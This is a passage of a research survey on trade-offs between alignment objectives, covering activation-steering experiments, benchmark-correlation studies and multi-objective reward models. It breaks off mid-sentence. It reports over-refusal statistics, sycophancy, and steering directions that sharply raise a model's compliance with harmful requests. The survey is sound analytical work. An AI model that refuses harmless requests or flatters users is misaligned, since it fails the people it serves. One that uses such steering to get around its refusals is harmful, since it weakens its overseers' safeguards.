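At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. To steer toward truthfulness, researchers record the activations for truthful and untruthful examples and subtract one average from the other:

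$$d = \mu_{\text{truthful}} - \mu_{\text{untruthful}}$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. While the model runs, the researchers can add a multiple of it to the activations h, or remove the part of h that lies along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha d \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - (h\cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

The coefficient α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. The vector d̂ is d scaled to length one. The researchers then run the tests for every other objective with and without the change.

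Unlike a correlational study, a steering experiment compares the same model's answers to the same prompts with and without the intervention, so any difference beyond chance comes from the intervention. But the steering direction may include more than truthfulness. If the truthful examples are also longer and more cautious, the subtraction leaves those differences in the direction, and any of them could cause a drop in helpfulness after steering.

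*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five directions, each meant for a different trait of an AI agent, and all five mainly made the agent act more independently. The direction for persistence changed the measure of independence by 1.29 standard deviations but the measure of persistence by only 0.52.

### SteeringSafety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The methods differ in how they estimate a direction and where they apply it. The benchmark has 18 datasets grouped into nine "perspectives": refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, reasoning, epistemic integrity, normative judgment, and social behaviors such as sycophancy. Steering refusal had the widest side effects, especially on social behaviors.

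The benchmark measures *entanglement* as the root-mean-square change on the datasets outside the steered perspective:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\big)^2}$$

Here y_i is the unsteered model's score on dataset i. Suppose steering changes four other scores by +2, −2, 0 and −10 percentage points. The squared changes sum to 108 and average 27, so the entanglement is the square root of 27, or about 5.2 points. The formula ignores whether a change is good or bad. The 10-point drop accounts for 93% of the sum.

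These are the results for hallucination and bias steering, averaged over models and methods:

| Perspective measured | Hallucination steering | Bias steering |
|---|---|---|
| Normative judgment (moral questions only) | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Social behaviors | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Bias | 2.9 | – |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Some of this is noise, which can only raise a root-mean-square. Each test of social behavior has about 110 prompts, so if steering flipped 10% of the answers at random, the score would typically change by 3 points, compared with 1.4 points on a reasoning test with 500 questions. The gap between social behaviors and reasoning may therefore partly reflect test size. There are 750 moral questions, so this kind of noise can't explain a change of 6.9 points.

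Across all the steering experiments, including those on refusal, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the entanglement, measured by squared changes. By count, 52% of the changes were harmful, 35% were beneficial and the rest were zero, so the harmful changes were larger as well as more common.

Many interventions did little to improve the behavior they targeted. Bias steering never closed more than 20% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. Four of the five methods for reducing hallucination in Gemma increased it on average. Side effects of a failed intervention are poor evidence that two objectives are linked, because the steering direction probably doesn't represent the objective it was meant to.

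### Political shifts in opposite directions

Siu and colleagues also had the models choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements from 750 of the TwinViews pairs used in the truthfulness study. Hallucination steering lowered the share of left-leaning choices by as much as 25 percentage points in some cases and raised it by as much as 28 in others. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right, although steering reduced hallucination in both. The changes were largest without a filter to reject interventions that alter the model's ordinary output too much.

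With 750 pairs, chance would rarely produce shifts of that size, but their practical importance is less clear. Under the standard settings, Gemma named neither option in 35% of cases and Llama in 67%, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the two options. Users may never see such a shift if the model normally names neither option.

The opposite signs are evidence against a fixed link between reducing hallucination and leaning left. They don't contradict the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained on truthfulness, because the objectives differ. The swings came from steering against *intrinsic* hallucination, in which a model contradicts the text in its prompt. One of the three tests for this gives the model false text and requires it to answer from that text. A model could do better on that test by deferring more to the prompt, without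 becoming more factually accurate.

Fairness also turned out to be more than one objective. The benchmark separates implicit bias (stereotyped answers to questions about people) from explicit bias (agreement with toxic statements about groups), and on Qwen, reducing implicit bias could increase explicit bias. In an additional experiment, two of the methods increased both kinds of bias when used to steer Llama toward better moral judgment.

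Siu and colleagues tried to limit side effects by steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the target prompts. For hallucination, this *conditional steering* usually worked best on the target and added only minor entanglement. It did worse for bias because the bias questions resembled ordinary instructions, so the intervention was active on both. Some entanglement comes from steering on prompts that don't need it, but conditional steering can't help when both objectives matter for the same prompt.

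### Asymmetric effects among 67 behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a larger matrix, covering 67 behaviors in three open models. They applied each steering direction at five strengths, all below the point where the text degenerated, and had a separate language model score every response for all 67 behaviors on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of behavior pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself produce effects this large.

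One trade-off, between elaborate and terse responses, explained about 64% of the variation in the side effects of steering. In the models' ordinary responses, the strongest common pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation in scores. An auditor who correlated scores from ordinary responses would therefore have greatly underestimated how closely the behaviors move together under steering. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

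The effects often depended on which behavior the researchers steered. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A correlation can't show this difference because it has only one value per pair.

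The similarity between two directions has the same limitation, and it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a direction changes as it passes through later layers. Using only unsteered text, they correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases where they expected the largest effects. Always guessing the more common outcome was right in 50% to 58% of cases.

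### Truthfulness against safe refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied whether making a model more truthful weakens its refusal of harmful requests. They trained a small component added to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a direction for hallucination. Applying this direction with a negative coefficient steers the model away from hallucination. They measured the model's accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions and how often it responded unsafely to the harmful requests in AdvBench and StrongReject.

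| Coefficient | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

No setting in the table clearly improves truthfulness while keeping the loss of safety small. At a coefficient of −2, accuracy rises from 14.4% to 15.6% and unsafe responses stay below 3%. But that gain of 1.2 points is only about one standard error, even if the test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and accuracy fell slightly at −1. The first clear gain comes at −3, where the loss of safety is already large.

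Two earlier methods for making models more truthful also increased unsafe responses, so the problem isn't limited to this one direction.

### A shared mechanism or general damage

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. They estimated which heads support false answers by turning off one head at a time and comparing the effect on correct and incorrect answers. They used a similar analysis to identify heads that support refusals, and the two sets overlapped. If they are right, weakening the heads behind false answers also weakens refusal.

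The overlap between the two sets of heads needs a baseline, like the 30% expected by chance in Tanwar and Atanasova's study of shared neurons. Both analyses used questions with two options labeled A and B, so heads that help the model choose a letter could appear in both sets even if they have nothing to do with truth or safety. Repeating the analysis on an unrelated two-option task, such as grammar questions, would show how much overlap the format creates.

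Strong steering might also damage the model. The steered model became more accurate, which suggests a more specific effect, but guessing can raise a low score, as it may have in the neuron-removal experiments. If each question had four or five options, guessing would score 20% to 25%, well above the 14.4% the model scored before steering.

The table has no measure of fluency or general ability, so it cannot show whether general damage to the model explains the result. A better experiment would report both at every coefficient, along with the effect of a random direction of the same length. If refusals fell sharply at −3 while fluency and arithmetic stayed the same, and the random direction had no effect, general damage would be an unlikely explanation. In SteeringSafety, reasoning changed by only about one point under hallucination and bias steering, so damage is probably not the main cause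 of the side effects there.

Changing a behavior that has little to do with safety can still make a model less safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward conciseness made it easier to get harmful answers from the model. A corrected version of the steering vector reduced this side effect and kept the intended effect, so at least part of the side effect came from something in the original vector that conciseness doesn't require.

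Siu and colleagues suggest *superposition* as a general explanation. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts have to share neurons, and changing the model along one direction affects several of them. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments don't identify the shared components.

### Keeping fine-tuning away from refusal features

If the problem is overlap, a developer could protect the part of the model's activity that refusal depends on. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this for fine-tuning, which can also weaken refusal when the training data are harmless. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of the overlapping heads into features, and kept those associated with refusal but not with hallucination. At each training step, they removed the part of the update that pointed along these features:

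$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

Here g is the gradient, S is the space spanned by the refusal features, and Π_S(g) is the part of g inside that space. The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The TruthfulQA scores here use a standard multiple-choice version of the benchmark and can't be compared with those in the steering table.

| Model | Average accuracy on seven tests | TruthfulQA | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongReject |
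|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusal features protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The protected model kept most of the gain in accuracy and refused about as reliably as the original. Mahmoud and colleagues also report a 19-point advantage over full fine-tuning, but that figure seems to come from an averaging error. The seven scores printed for full fine-tuning average 68.7%, not 56.15%, which makes the advantage about 6 points.

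A comparison with random features gives the best evidence that the choice of features matters. When the training data included some harmful examples, protecting random features left 40% of AdvBench responses unsafe, compared with 4% for protecting the refusal features. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 13% and 0%.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a new task without losing its refusals. But it doesn't directly test the trade-off in the steering experiment, because the researchers didn't repeat the strong truthfulness steering with the refusal features protected. We don't know whether the model could reach 26.1% on that test and still refuse harmful requests.

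### Kinds of agreement that can be steered separately

Some behaviors that look alike can be changed separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true claim (genuine agreement), and flattering the user. They estimated a direction for each from arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model already answered correctly.

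In Qwen3-30B, steering sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of the changes in genuine agreement and praise averaged 1.0 point. For steering genuine agreement, the corresponding figures were 8.7 and 0.4, and for praise they were 9.3 and 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and the rate of one of the other behaviors by 7.9.

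In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. Steering at different layers can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether two behaviors are entangled.

The main experiment may overstate how separate sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement are. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement therefore couldn't rise when Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up, and sycophantic agreement could barely fall when they steered genuine agreement down. A single direction for "agree more" could have produced both results. The finding for praise doesn't have this problem.

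A harder test avoids this problem, because the unsteered model agreed with false claims in about half of its responses. Steering the model to reduce sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and lowered genuine agreement by 0.2. Steering the model to increase genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and raised sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These results support the view that the two behaviors can be controlled separately, though the effects are small.

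Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with users on matters of taste and with correct facts. The model agreed with users who preferred cats to dogs and also with users who preferred dogs to cats. It agreed about equally often with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, so both kinds of agreement had room to fall. Buchan built one direction from general examples of agreement and disagreement and used it to make the model disagree more. Agreement on matters of taste fell by 89%, and agreement with correct facts fell by 14% to 20%, depending on the analysis. The responses stayed coherent at this steering strength but broke down when Buchan doubled it.

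The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement were largely distinct, but the direction overlapped equally with both. These results differ from Vennemeyer and colleagues', possibly because Buchan's examples contrast agreement with disagreement, while theirs separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy without making the model deny facts should therefore include agreement with true claims in the examples of behavior to preserve, and test the model on both true and false claims after steering.

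## Correlations between benchmark scores across many models

Researchers who can't train or steer a model can still test it and compare its scores with those of other models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. If models that do well on an honesty benchmark also tend to do well on a fairness benchmark, the two objectives may be linked. But the scores could also correlate because the two benchmarks have the same format, or because some models are better at tests in general.

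### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. A test has *convergent validity* if it correlates with tests of the same trait that use other methods, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates less with tests of different traits. Checking both requires tests that cover at least two traits and two methods. The table of correlations among these tests is called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

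Here is an invented matrix for honesty and fairness, each measured by multiple choice and by free response across many models:

| | Honesty, multiple choice | Fairness, multiple choice | Honesty, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, multiple choice | 0.57 | | |
| Honesty, free response | 0.35 | 0.07 | |
| Fairness, free response | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Multiple-choice tests of honesty and fairness correlate at 0.57. Two tests of the same objective in different formats correlate at only 0.35, and tests that differ in both objective and format correlate at 0.07, so most of the 0.57 must come from the shared format. A researcher who ran only the multiple-choice tests would miss this and might conclude that honest models tend to be fair.

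These numbers follow from a simple model of the scores. The objective accounts for 35% of the variance in each score, skill with the format for 50%, and noise for 15%. Honesty and fairness correlate at 0.2, and skill with one format is unrelated to skill with the other or to either objective. Tests that share only a format then correlate at

$$0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.2 = 0.57$$

and tests that share neither correlate at 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07.

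Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks for such a matrix. First, correlations between tests of the same trait should be well above zero. Second, they should exceed the correlations between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should ideally exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Of these three, the invented matrix fails only the third, because 0.35 is less than 0.57. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations under every method, which takes at least three traits to check.

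One of their real examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities (0.80 and 0.82). A halo effect among the classmates could explain this. Their honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. That test had a reliability of 0.38, so the correlation couldn't have been much higher than √(0.80 × 0.38), or 0.55, even if both methods had measured the same trait.

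When two tests of one trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske consider three explanations: neither test works, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. They also warn that nobody can show that a test measures something distinct from every other trait. An honesty test that doesn't correlate with fairness could still correlate with something nobody measured.

*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of the original method. The method uses raw correlations, which include measurement error, and has no formal significance tests. The line between trait and method can also be unclear. For example, a habit of answering with a single letter when asked to is a nuisance in an honesty test but the objective in a test of following instructions.

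### 53 models and 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind for AI safety, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 chat models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 measure capabilities such as reasoning and 39 measure safety. They sorted the safety benchmarks into seven concepts: refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behavior.

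Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks from the analysis. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the rankings seemed to depend on whether models used the expected answer format. For example, the instructions for bAbI, a test of simple reasoning, were to answer in one word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

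They found these format problems by comparing their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier benchmark study. The two studies shared only three models, which can be ranked in only six ways, so some unreliable benchmarks could have passed by luck.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues ranked the models on both and correlated the ranks. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap over model families, repeatedly drawing families at random with replacement and recomputing the correlations. The four Falcon3 models, for instance, probably have similar training, so treating them as independent observations would make the results look too precise.

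Safety benchmarks for the same concept often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than the average for capability benchmarks that shared a concept, and many pairs of benchmarks for refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. Some of the concepts are very broad, so this disagreement doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad. "Unsafe behavior", for example, includes both sycophancy and hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological and chemical weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on the hazardous-knowledge test, and the researchers scored refusals as wrong answers. A low score on that test can therefore result from missing knowledge or from refusals.

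Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Apart from summarization, benchmarks for different capability concepts correlated with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept did, so a model's rank in "reasoning" was hard to distinguish from its rank in "knowledge".

### One latent trait or two

Rankings ignore which questions each model got right. Desai and colleagues therefore also analyzed individual answers, using a model from educational testing called item response theory. The probability that model m answers question i correctly depends on the model's latent trait θ_m and the question's difficulty b_i:

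$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_i)$$

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one version in which each AI model has a single trait for both benchmarks, and another in which it has a separate trait for each. They held out 20% of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them, using the area under the curve (AUC). If one trait is enough, adding the second barely raises the AUC.

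| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Ethics and any capability | 0.012 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single trait predicts a model's answers on an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it predicts answers on two benchmarks for the same capability. This supports the view that the ethics benchmarks partly measure capability. The published intervals around these averages are very narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for the same safety concept), but they come from resampling the questions, not the models, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different set of 53 models.

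The two kinds of analysis can disagree because two benchmarks can rank models similarly yet produce different patterns of answers. Rankings on CALM, a bias benchmark, correlated at 0.57 with rankings on a test of matching database records, but the second trait still improved predictions for that pair by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal.

Refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal are the clearest case of conflicting safety objectives. When both were scored so that higher is better, their average correlation was −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

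It is less clear that these are two separate traits. The single-trait version can't represent an inverse relationship, so Desai and colleagues reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behavior before comparing them with capabilities, but they describe no such step for refusal and over-refusal. A single tendency to refuse could produce the gain of 0.062 by raising one score and lowering the other. The conflict may also be weakening, since the correlation was −0.51 among models released before October 2024 and −0.30 among later ones.

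### Tests that agree because of their format

Several bias benchmarks score race and gender separately, so their scores form a real multitrait-multimethod matrix. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same group from different benchmarks. The average difference was 0.72, compared with 0.22 in the invented matrix. Different tests of gender bias mostly didn't agree with each other, so although a model that stereotypes women may well stereotype racial groups too, that alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

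Desai and colleagues also ran a regression on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, predicting the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. When the researchers distinguished three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language-model judge and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

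This comparison can't separate format from concept very well. Language-model judges scored nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the judge-scored benchmarks and the refusal benchmarks are nearly the same set. The result depends heavily on the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, whose rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. Adding several multiple-choice refusal tests and some judge-scored reasoning tests would make the estimate much more reliable.

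Quirks of one judge are a less likely explanation. Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different judge, and none of their main results changed by more than 0.06.

### BBQ accuracy and general capability

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly.

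Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Scores on a fairness test from the DecodingTrust benchmark also correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias. The test asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and compares the predictions across groups, so a model that knows more about real income gaps can get a worse fairness score.

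Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest correlation between a bias benchmark and reasoning can be stronger. The finding still matters because developers rely on BBQ. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in their set that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

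The concern that safety scores track general capability goes back to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, using the weighted sum on which models differed most. They then correlated that score with safety benchmarks across chat models. Higher scores mean safer behavior in every row here:

| Safety benchmark | Rank correlation with capability |
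|---|---|
| ETHICS, on recognizing moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions that the text answers | 0.77 |
| BBQ, questions that the text doesn't answer | −0.37 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −0.67 |

The capability score accounts for 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, so a typical benchmark correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. TruthfulQA, which many of the studies described earlier use to measure honesty or truthfulness, is therefore almost as strongly correlated with general capability as a typical capability benchmark is.

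The correlations for the two kinds of BBQ question have opposite signs. Desai and colleagues averaged the two kinds, so it is hard to know whether the link with reasoning comes from questions like the one about Maria and John or from questions that the text answers.

### Agent-safety benchmarks

Similar problems affect tests of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four such benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. R-Judge tests how well a model judges whether other agents' recorded actions are unsafe.

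Eighteen models had results on all the benchmarks except AgentDojo, which covered only five. The models' rankings differed widely between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm (0.89) but correctly recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge, the lowest share of any model. Part of its AgentHarm score may reflect limited ability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

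Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognized as harmless. Among their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and judging harmless records fairly. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce for two unrelated scores.

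The scoring rule can also change the sign of a correlation. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, controlling for general knowledge. The correlation was +0.41 when the R-Judge score was the share of harmless records that a model recognized, and −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records recognized, although both scores come from the same answers. R-Judge's official score, F1, is also flawed because a model that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

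The audit's strongest correlation was between AgentHarm and a *jailbreak* test, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It was 0.72 across 19 models, after controlling for scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be weak or almost perfect. The interval is wide because the researchers resampled whole developers, and the 19 models came from only eight of them.

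The estimate also leaves out two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool tasks. When Wang and colleagues assumed both would have scored 0.90 for safety, the interval widened to −0.22 to 0.90.

Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so even a precise correlation of 0.72 would be evidence of convergent validity, not of a link between two objectives. Comparing the safety scores with success on ordinary retail tasks comes closer to testing safety against helpfulness. None of the safety scores had a clear relationship with retail success after the same adjustment, but with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62.

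### Differences in size, developer and training

Models differ in size, developer and training, and any of these differences can make two scores correlate. Suppose general capability is the only thing that connects TruthfulQA scores with resistance to sycophancy. Ren and colleagues' figures then imply a correlation of 0.81 × (−0.67), or −0.54, by the product rule used earlier for response length. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that training for truthfulness makes models sycophantic, even though the calculation includes no effect of training.

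The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found that scores on MATH and the reasoning test MuSR correlated at about +0.5 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a selected subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the underlying abilities extracted by statistical methods are often stand-ins for size, and shows that including size explicitly removes a dominant factor of this kind.

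A real effect of training can also be invisible across models. In this invented example, each developer has two versions of a model, and the second version has had more honesty training:

| Model | Honesty score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, version 1 | 50 | 60 |
| Developer A, version 2 | 60 | 50 |
| Developer B, version 1 | 60 | 70 |
| Developer B, version 2 | 70 | 60 |

For both developers, the extra training raises honesty by 10 points and lowers helpfulness by 10. But Developer B's models are larger and score 10 points higher on everything, so the correlation across all four models is exactly zero.

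Comparing models from the same developer would reveal the trade-off in this example. But a developer's real models usually differ in more than one part of their training, and many companies don't publish their models' sizes. Controlling for benchmark scores instead of size leaves some of the effect of capability in place, just as controlling for length left some of the effect of thoroughness in the earlier example. Checkpoints saved before and after a single training stage, like those in the sycophancy study by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, avoid most of these differences. Controlled training comparisons can go further by changing only the labels.

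Correlations across models are more useful for choosing the tests in those comparisons. If a researcher measured fairness by BBQ accuracy alone, honesty training that improved reasoning could appear to have made the model fairer. A second fairness test in a different format, and a reasoning test as a control, would help to distinguish better reasoning from greater fairness.

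## What correlated objectives mean for reward systems built from separate parts

A developer who finds that two objectives are correlated still has to combine them in one model. In a *modular* design, the developer builds the training signal from separate objectives and expects to adjust each one without disturbing the rest. Some designs score each response on every objective and take a weighted sum of the scores. Others train a separate model for each objective and add up the parameter changes.

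### Separate scores with weights

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each response 19 scores for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A linear layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model predicts the scores. A small *gating network* uses the prompt to set the weight of each score, so safety can count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and very little when the prompt asks for help with algebra. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to one.

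Most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so almost any mixture of them would have favored long responses. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had a rank correlation of zero with verbosity on UltraFeedback. With gating weights g_i, the final reward is

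$$\sum_i g_i r_i' = \sum_i g_i r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The correction thus amounts to a negative weight on verbosity, which the gating network couldn't have chosen by itself.

Each λ_i is the same for every prompt, so the correction can be right on average but wrong on most prompts. Suppose the helpfulness score rises by 0.8 for each unit of verbosity on essay prompts, where detail is useful, and by 0.2 on factual questions. With equal numbers of each prompt type, a λ of 0.5 removes the overall correlation. The corrected score still rises by 0.3 per unit on essays but falls by 0.3 on factual questions. A policy trained on this score would learn to pad its essays and cut its factual answers short.

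ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the conventional reward model that supplied its Llama layers. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the verbosity correction from the effects of the gating network and the additional ratings. The evaluation also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on ArmoRM would behave.

ArmoRM's separately named scores come from the same Llama layers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the model's internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found cosine similarities between 0.341 and 0.954. None of the pairs was close to perpendicular, so a change that raises one of these qualities will tend to raise the others. In Nadaf's tests of what ArmoRM rewards, length had almost no effect, while confident wording and formatting raised the reward. These results are consistent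 with the correction removing a preference for length but leaving related preferences in place, though each test used only two or three pairs of responses.

### Separately trained parameter changes

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, combine objectives after training. They start with one fine-tuned language model and use DPO to train four copies on PKU-SafeRLHF. The first learns from the helpfulness labels and the second from the same labels reversed. The other two do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of the reversed copy from those of the normal one gives a *preference vector*:

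$$\phi_{\text{helpful}} = \theta_{\text{helpful}+} - \theta_{\text{helpful}-}$$

The final model is the starting model plus a multiple of each vector:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1\,\phi_{\text{helpful}} + \eta_2\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

A developer can change η₁ or η₂ in seconds without retraining anything.

The subtraction should also largely cancel changes that come from the texts rather than the labels, such as a habit picked up from the dataset's format, because both helpfulness copies were trained on the same texts. The method therefore includes the reversed-label control proposed earlier for cross-evaluation. The subtraction doesn't remove shared features, because those predict the labels. If longer responses usually win on helpfulness, the helpfulness vector includes a preference for length.

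These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with both multiples set to 1. Two existing models from the Safe RLHF project supplied the scores, and higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Training of the two objectives | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Vectors | Separate, with DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Reward Soup | Separate, with PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 |
| Safe RLHF | Joint, with PPO | 1.58 | 5.44 |
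| BFPO | Joint, with a variant of DPO | 0.74 | −1.59 |
| DPO with safety first | Joint, with DPO | 0.72 | −0.45 |

Preference Vectors beat both joint DPO-based methods on both objectives. The two PPO methods were less helpful but more harmless, and their results were similar even though one trains the objectives separately and the other jointly. The training algorithm therefore seems to matter at least as much as separate versus joint training. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, also ranked Preference Vectors first for helpfulness and third for harmlessness. This second check is useful because the models used for the table's scores were also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and would reward any shortcut the vectors had picked up from it.

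Adding vectors works as intended only if the helpfulness vector has little effect on harmlessness. Write s for the model's harmlessness, a for the helpfulness vector and b for the harmlessness vector. Leaving out the curvature terms that involve only one of the vectors,

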